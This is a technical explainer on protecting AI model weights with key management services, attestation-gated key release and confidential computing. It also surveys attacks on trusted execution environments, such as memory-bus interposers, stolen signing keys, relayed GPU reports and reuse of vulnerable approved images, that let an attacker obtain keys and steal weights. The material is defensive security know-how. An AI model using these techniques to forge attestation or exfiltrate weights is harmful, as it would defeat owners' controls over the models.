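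AWS recommends this arrangement only to customers whose regulators require it, because the customer becomes responsible for the proxy, the HSM, the network and the power supply. When AWS launched the feature, it quoted one of its product managers, who described the customer's connection to the key as essential and very fragile.

### Logs and an offline KMS

A KMS can log every key request, and these requests are easier to monitor for weights than for most data because a server needs the data key only when it loads the model. The owner can compare the log with the planned starts and investigate any request that doesn't match one.

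Logs usually reveal a theft after it has happened. Elastic's rule *AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy* searches AWS's audit log for policy edits every five minutes. An attacker who has already downloaded the ciphertext needs only one edit and one decryption request, and could finish both between two searches. The rule detects only edits to the key policy, so the owner needs other rules to catch permissions added through IAM or grants.

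The KMS log also doesn't record what happens to the data key after it is unwrapped. AWS gives the example of an encrypted disk that can run for months on one unwrapped data key without contacting the KMS again. An intruder could likewise copy the data key from a server's memory without creating an entry in the KMS log.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. If an owner loads a model once a week and needs the KMS for ten minutes, the key is reachable for about 0.1% of the time. For the rest of the week, an attacker with a stolen login can't reach the key unless the login also lets them reconnect the KMS. But the attacker can wait for the next load. A service that adds and removes servers all day would also have to keep the KMS connected almost constantly.

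### Rotating a key and re-encrypting the weights

Rotation means replacing a key with a new one. It can involve very different amounts of work, and the kind that takes the least work does little for security.

| Operation | What changes | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the wrapping key | The KMS uses new key material for future requests to wrap a data key | The KMS can still unwrap every old data key |
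| Rewrap the data key | The same 32-byte data key gets a new wrapping | Anyone who copied the data key can still use it |
| Re-encrypt the weights | The files get a new data key and 400 GB of new ciphertext | Old copies of the files still open with the old data key |

AWS's automatic rotation does only the first of these. AWS keeps all earlier versions of a wrapping key until the owner deletes the whole key, and says that rotation therefore adds no security benefit. It recommends rotation only to customers who must rotate keys under a regulation or contract. AWS also says that rotation doesn't re-encrypt any data or reduce the harm from a compromised data key.

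If the owner no longer trusts the old wrapping key or its administrators, rewrapping helps only if the owner also destroys that key or every copy of a data key wrapped under it. AWS has a function for rewrapping, ReEncrypt, which never shows the data key to the caller. But Trail of Bits points out that it doesn't support attestation. Someone with permission to use ReEncrypt could rewrap the data key under a wrapping key they control and then unwrap it, so the owner should guard this permission as carefully as permission to decrypt.

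If the data key itself has leaked, the owner has to re-encrypt the weights. At 1 GB per second, this takes about seven minutes for the 400 GB model, so time is rarely the obstacle. But the machine that re-encrypts the weights holds them in plaintext, so it needs the same protection as a server that runs the model. Re-encryption doesn't protect old files that the attacker has already copied. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one KMS key for too many copies of a model, so that a single compromise exposes less.

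### What revoking a key can't undo

When an owner disables a wrapping key, new requests to use it fail almost immediately, but data keys that servers have already unwrapped keep working. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk. While the disk is attached to a server, the server's hardware holds the plaintext data key, so the server can keep reading and writing after the wrapping key is disabled. If someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again, the attachment fails because the KMS can no longer unwrap the data key.

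Once a model is loaded, the server no longer needs the KMS or the data key, because the weights are already in plaintext in the accelerators' memory. The model can answer requests until the machine stops. Suppose a provider ships its model to a bank and revokes the key when the contract ends. The bank can't load the model again, but it can keep using it by leaving the machine on, unless the provider's software inside the TEE is designed to shut itself down.

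### When the KMS is unavailable

The same behaviour limits the damage from an outage. If the KMS fails, replicas already running continue to serve users, but new ones can't unwrap the data key. The owner can't add capacity when demand rises, and a crashed server can't reload the model. If all the replicas restart together, for instance after a power cut, the model stays offline until the KMS returns. Keeping spare replicas loaded reduces this risk, but each one occupies eight accelerators in the example.

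AWS copies each ordinary wrapping key to several HSMs in separate data centres within a region. Trail of Bits recommends multi-region keys for systems that have to survive the loss of a whole region. An owner who uses an external key store has to provide this reliability themselves. AWS warns that requests can fail if the owner's equipment typically takes more than 250 milliseconds to respond, and that these failures affect every AWS service that uses those keys.

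Deleting the wrapping key is worse than an outage, because every data key wrapped only under it becomes permanently unreadable. An attacker with an administrator's login could do this as sabotage. Trail of Bits advises owners to set an alarm for deletion requests and a waiting period before deletion long enough for staff to respond. An owner can also wrap a second copy of the data key under a wrapping key in another account. That copy would survive the deletion, but the other account's administrators could also decrypt the model.

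## Releasing the key only to a machine that proves what it runs

Without attestation, an administrator whose login satisfies the KMS could start a machine that copies the weights. Attestation prevents this because a service called the key broker releases the key only after the verifier has accepted the machine's report of its software. If the machine runs different software, its report doesn't match the owner's approved values and it doesn't get the key.

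### How a machine measures its software

The report is useful only if the software it describes can't falsify it. In a measured boot, each stage of the startup hashes the next stage before running it. The firmware hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and so on. Many machines keep these hashes in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or a virtual equivalent, in registers called PCRs. Software can't set a PCR to a value of its choice. It can only mix a new measurement m into the old value:

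PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings. A malicious kernel can add more measurements after it starts, but it can't remove its own measurement. To reach the approved value anyway, an attacker would have to find a different input with the same hash, which is infeasible. In a CVM, the chain starts with the CPU, which measures the virtual machine's initial contents before any of the machine's software runs.

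The chain also has to cover everything that can access the weights. If it includes the kernel but not the disk that holds the inference server, the operator can replace the server program without changing the measurements. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a design in which the measurements change if anyone alters the bootloader, kernel, drivers, startup services, inference server or any setting relevant to the policy.

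### One release, message by message

The *KBS Attestation Protocol* defines the messages that Trustee, an open-source key broker, uses. Suppose a CVM has started and downloaded the 400 GB of ciphertext, and now needs the data key.

1. Request. A client program in the CVM connects to the broker over HTTPS and names the type of TEE it runs in. HTTPS lets the client check the broker's identity. Without that check, an impostor could send a different key along with altered weights encrypted under it, and only the owner's signature on the weights would give the swap away.
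2. Challenge. The broker replies with a nonce, a fresh random value that the client must include in its evidence. Without it, an attacker could send an old report.
3. Temporary key. The client generates a new key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE. It hashes the public key together with the nonce, and the hardware includes this hash in the report it signs. Without the hash, the operator could forward a genuine report with a different public key attached, and the broker would encrypt the data key to the operator.
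4. Evidence. The client sends the CPU's report and the reports from the accelerators. Without the accelerator reports, the CVM could receive the key and then copy the weights to a GPU that has its protection switched off, where the host can read them.
5. Verification. The broker forwards the evidence to the verifier, which traces the signatures to the manufacturers' certificates, checks the nonce and the hash of the public key, and compares the measurements with the approved values. If the verifier skipped the signatures, anyone could invent a report. If it skipped the comparison, any genuine TEE would pass, including one running a program that uploads the weights.
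6. Decision. The broker checks whether its policy allows this machine to have this particular key. Without a separate rule for each key, a machine approved for one model could collect the keys to all of them.
7. Response. The broker encrypts the data key with a random symmetric key, and encrypts that symmetric key to the CVM's temporary public key. It does this in addition to using HTTPS, because an HTTPS connection can end at a proxy outside the TEE, where the operator could read the data key.
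8. Unwrapping. The client uses its private key to recover the symmetric key and then the data key, both in the TEE's memory. If a helper program on the host did this instead, the host would have the data key and the other checks would be useless.

The nonce is necessary even though the broker's response is encrypted. An attacker who resends an old report normally can't decrypt the data key they get back, because it is encrypted with the public key in that report. But if a flaw in the old software let the attacker extract the matching temporary private key, they can decrypt it. Without a nonce, this attack still works after the owner patches the flaw.

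After a successful check, the broker also issues a token and a session identifier, so the CVM can request further keys without repeating the exchange. This saves time for a server that needs several secrets, but the broker then relies on evidence from the start of the session.

The temporary key is an RSA or elliptic-curve key, so the HTTPS connection needs ML-KEM to protect the data key from someone who records the exchange.

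### Who builds, launches and approves in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture covers a provider that ships an encrypted model to a customer such as a bank. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider builds and signs the virtual machine image, encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy. It then loads the keys and the policy into a KMS on the customer's premises. The bank, as the platform operator, configures the firmware, the host's operating system and the GPUs' confidential mode, and launches the provider's image. The bank can therefore choose whether to run the model, but only with software the provider allows.

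When the CVM asks for the key, the verifier rejects:

- evidence that is out of date or doesn't contain the current nonce
- firmware or guest measurements that aren't on the approved list
- a machine with a required security feature switched off
- a certificate that its issuer has revoked
- a GPU in a state that the policy doesn't allow

With the KMS in the bank's building, the provider has to be sure that nobody at the bank can edit the KMS's rules. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives the provider control of the model-key policy.

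Control of the approved values matters just as much, and NVIDIA's documents differ on who has it. In the threat model, the model owner defines the approved measurements and a key-release authority manages the verifier's reference values. In the edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes, the common system for running containers across many servers, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the reference values. If the bank can register reference values alone, it can modify the image, register the new measurement and receive the key. A provider should therefore require its own signature on every reference value.

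NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests to run before the system goes into service. In one, an approved CVM attests and receives a harmless sample key. In the others, the tester changes the number of virtual processors or the disk image, takes a GPU out of confidential mode, or lets a certificate expire, and the CVM must not get the key. These tests are more informative than the first, which a broker would pass even if it gave the key to every machine.

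The checks slow maintenance because a new driver or security patch changes the measurements, and the provider has to approve the new values before updated machines can get the production key. The verifier also needs NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU firmware, so a site without an internet connection needs a copy downloaded in advance.

NVIDIA tested the design on servers with AMD's SEV-SNP and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, using Fortanix's products as the verifier and key manager. Each server reported about 760 GiB of GPU memory, enough for the 400 GB example.

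### Tying the accelerators to the CPU

For the example model, the verifier needs a report on the CVM and one from each of the eight GPUs. All nine can be genuine without coming from the same server. Suppose the operator has server A, whose GPUs are in confidential mode, and server B, which runs an approved CVM but has ordinary GPUs whose memory the host can read. If the operator can send B's CVM report together with A's GPU reports, every value matches the approved list. The broker then releases the key to B, which copies the weights to its unprotected GPUs.

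The approved software in the CVM has to collect the GPU reports itself, because putting the same nonce in all nine reports doesn't show that they come from the same server. The operator can pass one nonce to two servers. The software can open an encrypted session with each attached GPU and check that the report comes from the GPU at the other end. It can then put a hash of the eight GPU reports into the data that the CPU signs. This gives the verifier evidence that approved software collected the reports, and the operator can't swap one without changing the hash.

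*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, defines a format for the result of such a combined check, for Intel CVMs with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. In the July version on the IETF site, the key holder releases a secret only if every component belongs to one trusted unit. That is the right rule for a model split over eight GPUs, because if the key were released when one GPU failed the check, the host could read 50 GB of the weights.

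An owner who combines the evidence also depends on more than one verifier. Intel's Trust Authority service checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's cloud service, and returns a single token with both results. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and if it is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. In either case, a new server can't load the model. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* recommends the cloud service for most production systems, but an owner can also check GPU evidence on the machine itself or host the verifier.

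### What a measurement says about the code

A measurement identifies a program exactly, but it doesn't show what the program does. If the approved inference server has a function that saves the weights to an outside address, the broker still releases the key, because the server's measurement matches the approved value. *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), an article about Trustee by the cloud provider kvant, says that signed reports prove the measurements came from a genuine TEE, but not that the workload is trustworthy.

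Boot measurements also describe the software only as it was at startup. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over the inference server an hour later, the files on the disk are unchanged, and a new report can show the same approved values.

Someone therefore has to examine the code before approving its measurement. Reviewers read source code, but the machine measures compiled files, so reviewers need a way to confirm that the files came from that source. Compiling the same source twice often produces different files, because the tools insert dates and folder names or process files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences. The provider publishes or shares the source and build instructions, and the reviewer compiles the source independently. If both get the same files, the reviewer can calculate the expected measurement and compare it with the one in the machine's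 report.

This protects the provider from an attacker who has broken into its build server and added a backdoor that isn't in the source. It also helps assure the bank that the provider's image won't send the bank's data elsewhere. NVIDIA treats reproducible builds and source review as extras for high-assurance deployments. In its ordinary arrangement, the parties agree on signed files and measured builds without reading each other's code. That arrangement does not meet RAND's SL4, which requires that someone specify and audit the code in advance.

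A reproducible build can still contain bad code, so the reviewer also has to look for every way the weights could get out. Inference software often includes functions for saving a checkpoint, writing a memory dump after a crash, recording detailed logs or attaching a debugger. It is safest to leave these functions out of the image. NVIDIA's image contains the inference server, the attestation client, GPU libraries and a few supporting programs, with SSH (remote login) disabled. NVIDIA allows an emergency login route if the parties approve it separately, and a reviewer should count that route as a way to export the weights.

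Blocking outgoing connections also helps, but the block has to be part of the measured image. A bank that wanted to steal the model could remove a block outside the CVM, because the bank runs the surrounding network. Even at 1 MB per second, a program could send out all 400 GB in less than five days.

### AWS, Azure, Google and Trustee compared

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each let an owner make key release depend on attestation, and Trustee lets an owner run the broker independently of all three. They differ most in how they handle the accelerators.

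| | Who checks the evidence | What the owner can require | Machines with accelerators | Accelerator evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | AWS KMS | An approved machine image or signing certificate | NVIDIA H100 to B300 and GB200, Amazon's Trainium2 | Not part of the key policy |
| Azure Secure Key Release | Microsoft Azure Attestation | Exact values in a signed token | H100 | Separate NVIDIA attestation |
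| Google Confidential Space | Google or Intel | An approved container image, with debugging off and the GPU's confidential mode on | One H100 | Included in the token |
| Trustee | Trustee, usually with NVIDIA's service for the GPU | Any rule that the owner writes | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on the operator's servers | Combined with the CPU evidence |

AWS has the widest choice of accelerators. In September 2025, it extended attestation from Nitro Enclaves, its small isolated TEEs, to ordinary virtual machines (AWS, 2025). The owner builds a machine image, records its reference measurements and writes them into the key policy (AWS, *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*). The machine attaches a signed attestation document to its request, and AWS KMS encrypts the data key with the public key in that document. By July 2026, supported machines included AWS's H100, B200, B300 and GB200 types.

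But the document describes the software that the virtual machine booted, as recorded by Amazon's virtual TPM, and doesn't include a report from the GPU. Amazon also produces the document. This protects the weights well from the owner's administrators if the owner builds an image that nobody can log in to. It is much weaker as proof that Amazon can't read them.

If the policy lists the exact boot files and their startup options, the owner has to change it with every update. The policy can instead accept any image signed with the owner's certificate, but according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, old images signed with that certificate then keep passing until the owner replaces it.

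On Azure, a CVM first gets a token, valid for eight hours, from Microsoft's attestation service. The key vault compares values in the token with the release policy. If they match, the vault encrypts the key to a temporary public key listed in the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't decrypt the key. In Microsoft's guide, the released key is an RSA or elliptic-curve key that the owner has marked as exportable. If the owner uses such a key to wrap data keys, the CVM receives the wrapping key itself. An intruder in that CVM could then unwrap every data key under it, whereas AWS KMS would have released only one data key.

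The example policy in the guide is also too loose for weights. It requires a genuine AMD CVM that meets Azure's standards, but sets no condition on the software inside. The guide has the reader log in to the CVM and run the release script by hand, which another administrator with the same access could also do. An owner would need to add conditions on the software and remove login access.

Azure has GPU machines with a confidential mode, the NCCads H100 v5 series, which Microsoft describes as combining AMD CVMs with H100s. Microsoft's service assesses the CVM, while NVIDIA's attestation covers the GPU. The token in Microsoft's example contains nothing about a GPU. The software in the CVM could check the GPU before requesting the key, but this works only if the release policy requires that particular software.

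Google's Confidential Space puts GPU evidence into the same token as the CPU evidence. The workload collects the token and presents it to the key holder, which can be Google's identity system or an outside key manager. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists the values a policy can check, such as the hash of the container image, whether debugging is off, and the GPU's firmware version. A workload can also request a custom token with up to six nonces of 8 to 88 bytes each, enough to hold a hash of a temporary public key.

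Another value in the token records the GPU's confidential mode, which can be off, on or "DEVTOOLS". In DEVTOOLS mode, the GPU appears to work as it does in confidential mode, but its protections are disabled. A policy that only rules out "off" would therefore release the key to an unprotected GPU. Google says this value attests only to the GPU driver, not to the whole device, so an owner should also check the firmware version.

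H100 support became generally available on 29 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*. In May, Google added Intel's Trust Authority as an independent verifier, so an owner no longer has to rely on Google to verify its own machines. But Confidential Space supports only one GPU per machine, and a single H100 can't hold the 400 GB example.

Trustee consists of a key broker, a verifier and a store of reference values. It accepts evidence from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM TEEs, among others. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that the verifier can pass the GPU's report to NVIDIA's service. Trustee is the most flexible of the four but leaves the most work to the owner, who has to run the broker reliably, connect it to a KMS and keep the reference values correct. *Chapter 3. Configure* shows that Red Hat's version includes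 a separate policy for GPU attestation, which saves part of this work.

By default, Trustee refuses any request without valid TEE evidence. It also includes a test mode. In NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide, readers send a request with fake evidence, and the refusal shows that the broker is working. An owner has to make sure that later policy changes don't let fake evidence through.

Of these options, Trustee on the operator's own servers, or a commercial equivalent such as Fortanix's, best suits a model that needs eight GPUs. AWS has large enough machines, but the owner has to trust Amazon's claims about the hardware.

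### Release conditions that come with the model

All these systems keep the release policy in the broker or the key service, separate from the model. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open specification called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which attaches the policy to the model's identity. Like an ordinary signed manifest, a WCM shows which weights the owner published, but it also lists the software measurements and the kinds of hardware evidence that a machine needs before it can decrypt those weights.

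The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes a process in which the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the policy. The exchange resembles Trustee's, with a single-use nonce, CPU evidence, GPU evidence where the policy requires it, and a temporary public key that the broker uses to encrypt the model's key. The broker must also know in advance which manifest to accept. Otherwise an attacker could write a more permissive one and sign it with their own keys, and the signatures would be valid.

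WCM also addresses the case of a bank that keeps a loaded model running after its contract ends. The machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. This depends on the approved software enforcing these rules and on a clock that the customer can't turn back. Siddique acknowledges that the key may still be in memory after the Python code marks it as wiped.

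The evidence that WCM works on real hardware comes from OPAQUE. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. That makes the kit's build reproducible, but a model owner would need the whole serving image to be reproducible too.

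The public demonstration is much more limited. It runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The broker released the key when Siddique gave it an approved measurement, and refused when he gave it a different one because that measurement wasn't on the list. The 91 public tests also pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence.

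The demonstration shows that the policy logic works, but the broker could pass it and still accept a forged GPU report. A provider considering WCM would have to repeat the refusal tests on the machines it plans to use, with a real GPU taken out of confidential mode.

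## How the proof can be forged, relayed or out of date

A key broker can pass every refusal test and still give the data key to a thief. It never examines the machine itself, only signed evidence about it, and that evidence can mislead it in four ways:

- An attacker steals a chip's signing key and writes false reports with valid signatures.
- The report is genuine but comes from a different machine than the one that will hold the weights.
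- The report is genuine and describes an approved image with a known security flaw.
- The verifier makes a mistake, such as skipping a signature check or accepting a machine in debug mode.

### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

A CVM uses ordinary memory modules outside the CPU. The CPU encrypts the data it sends to them over a set of wires called the memory bus. An attacker who can open the server can still record or redirect this traffic by inserting a small circuit board called an interposer.

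Server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt it directly but can recognise repeated values and gradually work out what some of them stand for. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step back from Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers. Intel made the change to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

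The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft, which used this weakness to extract model weights by observing encrypted memory. AMD's newer processors can hide even the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone with a device on the bus.

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of the recent cheap attacks. The attack broke AMD's SEV-SNP attestation for about $10 by altering memory modules so that two addresses pointed to the same memory location. AMD then added a startup check for such duplicate addresses and included its result in the attestation report (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

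Battering RAM, published in autumn 2025 by many of the same researchers, defeats that check. Its interposer behaves normally during startup and starts redirecting memory later, according to the researchers' website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, the university where several of them work, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the attack could falsify SEV-SNP attestation and could read and write memory in Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects single programs.

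WireTap, which appeared at the same time, only records traffic. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap recovered an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. A model's key broker similarly sends a data key to a machine that passes attestation.

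Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, which current servers use. An earlier study had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They recovered a key from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its highest status. With that key, they could sign false reports for both SGX and TDX.

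Reported times for this range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about fifteen, in the Ritual engineer's review. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which is a real obstacle for an outsider but not for the company that runs the server.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from a program inside a CVM, even with AMD's ciphertext hiding switched on. This result is weaker than the one on Intel because the key was not AMD's attestation key. But an attacker who can take keys from inside a CVM may not need to forge anything. On an Intel machine, the researchers took a private key directly from a Secret Network program and used it to obtain the network's master key. A CVM that loads a model holds a similar private key, a temporary one that it uses to receive the data key.

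The table adds two attacks from 2026 that need no physical access.

| Attack | Processors | Access and cost | What the attacker gained | Accelerator attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon and AMD SEV-SNP servers, with DDR4 | Physical, under 50 euros | SGX memory contents, false SEV-SNP attestation | Not demonstrated |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon, with DDR4 | Physical, under $1,000 | SGX signing key | Not demonstrated |
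| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 | Physical and host software, under $1,000 | Intel signing key, keys inside an AMD CVM | Passed with another computer's report |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Host software and firmware, no special equipment | Root secret behind the chip's signing keys | Not demonstrated |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD EPYC | Host software, no special equipment | CVM memory contents, false attestation | Not demonstrated |

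### What a forged report does to the model

Suppose an administrator at the bank from the earlier examples has stolen a signing key from one Intel server and already has the 400 GB of ciphertext. They write a report containing the approved measurements, the broker's nonce and their own public key, and sign it with the stolen key. The broker checks the signature, nonce, public key and measurements, and all of them pass. It logs a normal release and sends the data key, so the administrator can decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

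TEE.fail presents a demonstration report that contained nonsense measurements and still verified as "UpToDate". A broker that compares measurements with an approved list would have refused that report, but a forger can copy approved measurements because they aren't secret.

Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, without stealing a key from a GPU. They then ran two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

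This works because the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the GPU's confidential mode can't operate without a CVM. Putting a hash of the GPU reports into the data the CPU signs doesn't help, because an attacker with the CPU's signing key can sign any hash. An owner with strict rules for GPU evidence who accepts any valid Intel signature is therefore only as safe as the least protected Intel server the broker will accept.

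### Two software attacks from 2026

An attacker who needs only software can work remotely and on many servers at once. Fabricked, a software-only attack, exploits how AMD processors set up memory routing during startup. According to Tom's Hardware, it lets a malicious cloud host read and write a CVM's memory and forge its attestation reports, with a 100% success rate and without running any code inside the CVM.

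The other attack undermines AMD's main defence against old firmware. AMD derives each chip's signing key from a root secret and the version number of its firmware. In simplified form, the value for version v is

s_v = H^(255−v)(root)

where H is a hash function applied 255 − v times. Firmware version 10 gets a value hashed 245 times and version 11 gets one hashed 244 times. Anyone can hash once more to go from 11 to 10, but nobody can undo a hash to go from 10 to 11. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore can't sign reports that claim to come from a newer version.

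All of this depends on keeping the root secret from the firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. In the first step (MilanLaunchy), they used a flaw disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. In the second (BadFuse), they used missing write protection in the chip's permanent storage to get the secret. With it, they could sign valid reports for any firmware version.

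AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on the second step, because the attack depends on the first. This reply doesn't resolve the problem, because a server's operator can reinstall the old firmware, and AMD designed the versioned keys so that a break-in to old firmware would not matter. The safest policy for valuable weights is to refuse Milan processors, whatever firmware version they report.

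### Genuine evidence from another machine

An attacker may be able to relay a genuine report instead of forging one. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that attestation establishes the properties of the environment described in the evidence. The recipient also needs proof that this environment is at the other end of the connection. Without that proof, an attacker can pass along a report from a genuine confidential virtual machine while receiving the data on another machine.

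The normal release protocol prevents this for the CPU by encrypting the data key to a public key named in the report. But designers can easily make mistakes when they connect attestation to an encrypted session. In a talk, Sardar (2026) presented a formal analysis of ways to combine attestation with TLS. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, and relay attacks and how to prevent them were a main part of it. An owner is safer with a protocol that has been analyzed this way than with a new one.

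Even a report with the right public key doesn't show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential machines, and the Ritual engineer says that running it on a TDX server at home produces a report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. Azure and AWS attestations do include the cloud company's own signature.

Location matters because a physical attack is much easier in private. A thief can take the ciphertext and the approved image to a server in their own building, start the image there and receive the data key in the server's TEE, because the evidence is genuine and the software is approved. The thief can then take as long as necessary to get the key out of memory.

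### Bring your own vulnerable enclave

An attacker can also use software that the owner once approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", where enclave is another word for a TEE. Suppose the owner released version 1 of its inference server in January, found in March that a malformed request could take it over, and moved every server to version 2. If the release policy still lists the measurement of version 1, the attack is simple:

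1. The attacker starts a saved copy of version 1 on genuine hardware.
2. The machine attests correctly and receives the data key.
3. The attacker sends the malformed request, takes over the program and copies the weights.

The patch protects only the servers that run version 2, and the attacker can choose to start version 1. The owner has to remove the old measurement from the policy so that the broker refuses version 1 even when its evidence is valid. Keeping the old image secret isn't a realistic defence, because in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design the image normally isn't confidential and every customer has a copy.

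After the removal, any server still running version 1 keeps working, but it can't get the data key again if it restarts. For a routine update, the owner can replace the servers first and remove the measurement afterward. If the update fixes a flaw that exposes the weights, it makes more sense to remove the measurement at once and accept a temporary shortage of servers. The owner also has to check every place that holds a copy of the policy. If one customer's broker keeps the old list, an attacker can use that broker.

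If the policy accepts any image with the owner's signature, the owner instead has to add a minimum version number or replace the signing certificate. An owner who has frozen the policy can't make any of these changes. Removal doesn't undo a theft, so if an attacker might have used the flaw before March, the owner should treat the data key as stolen.

Some flaws come from outside the measured image. When a virtual machine starts, its host supplies descriptions of the hardware, called ACPI tables, which can contain small programs for the operating system to run. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called BadAML, in which a malicious host uses these programs to run its own code in the kernel of a CVM. According to Shen and Qin, the attack works because the startup measurements leave the tables out. The report then shows an approved image even though the host has changed what that image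 does. The Ritual engineer's review says that Intel's TDX firmware can measure the tables if the operator configures it correctly, but that Google doesn't publish signed reference values for them. An owner should therefore also ask what the measurements leave out.

### When the verifier is wrong

An attacker with a stolen key can defeat a verifier that works correctly, but a faulty verifier is easier to defeat because the attacker doesn't need a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example that if a KMS validates the signature incorrectly, an attacker could replace the approved image with a malicious one and still pass. They also warn that if the signature relies on a weak hash function, an attacker might find two images with the same hash.

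A simpler mistake is to accept a TEE in debug mode, which is useful during development because it lets an outsider inspect the program as it runs. The attestation report shows that the mode is on, but a verifier that ignores this setting will release the key to a machine whose memory an outsider can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if a debug TEE can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably also decrypt them outside a TEE.

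A verifier can also receive evidence that is valid but incomplete. Chutes, a company that sells confidential GPU computing, describes systems that produce a valid CPU report while the GPU and its memory are outside the protected area. Chutes has a commercial interest in criticising its competitors, but the problem is plausible because some cloud services keep GPU evidence separate from the CPU's.

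The security company CENSUS tested attestation on early Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. The basic process worked as expected, but the verifier had to trust firmware that nobody outside the vendors could examine.

A vendor's status label can also be out of date. Unmitigated Risk reports that in 2022 vulnerable platforms kept a trusted attestation status for months after researchers disclosed the flaw. A broker that relied only on the vendor's label would have kept releasing keys to those machines, so an owner needs a way to set stricter rules quickly.

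### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD both consider the physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new work doesn't change the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company therefore plans no mitigations. After Battering RAM, Intel had urged customers to secure their servers and pointed to a memory encryption feature on some Xeons that can offer additional protection, according to SecurityWeek.

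Neither company could easily fix existing processors, even if it wanted to. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said a microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions) can't alter the memory encryption engine. The weakness will therefore remain for as long as the hardware is in use.

AMD applies its threat model less strictly than its statement suggests. It declined to mitigate the memory redirection attack in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, but in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* it released fixes for another attack that it also considered outside the threat model. It also added a startup check after BadRAM. AMD seems willing to stop physical attacks when a firmware change is enough.

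Schneier on Security rejects the vendors' argument, saying that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential computing company, say the attacks confirm that the vendors were right to exclude physical access, because the technology was never able to resist it. They acknowledge that this is awkward in a cloud, where the company that owns the hardware usually also runs the hypervisor. The customer then has to trust that company not to tamper with the memory bus while distrusting everything its software does.

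That split is reasonable for a large cloud company. Its hypervisor administrators are mostly different people from the technicians who can touch the servers. It also has guards and cameras, and it could lose many customers over an attack. The Ritual engineer calls a physical attack there loud, because several people would have to bring equipment in, attach it to a running server and take it out without anyone reporting them. Confidential computing still provides real protection in such a building against a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest remote administrator.

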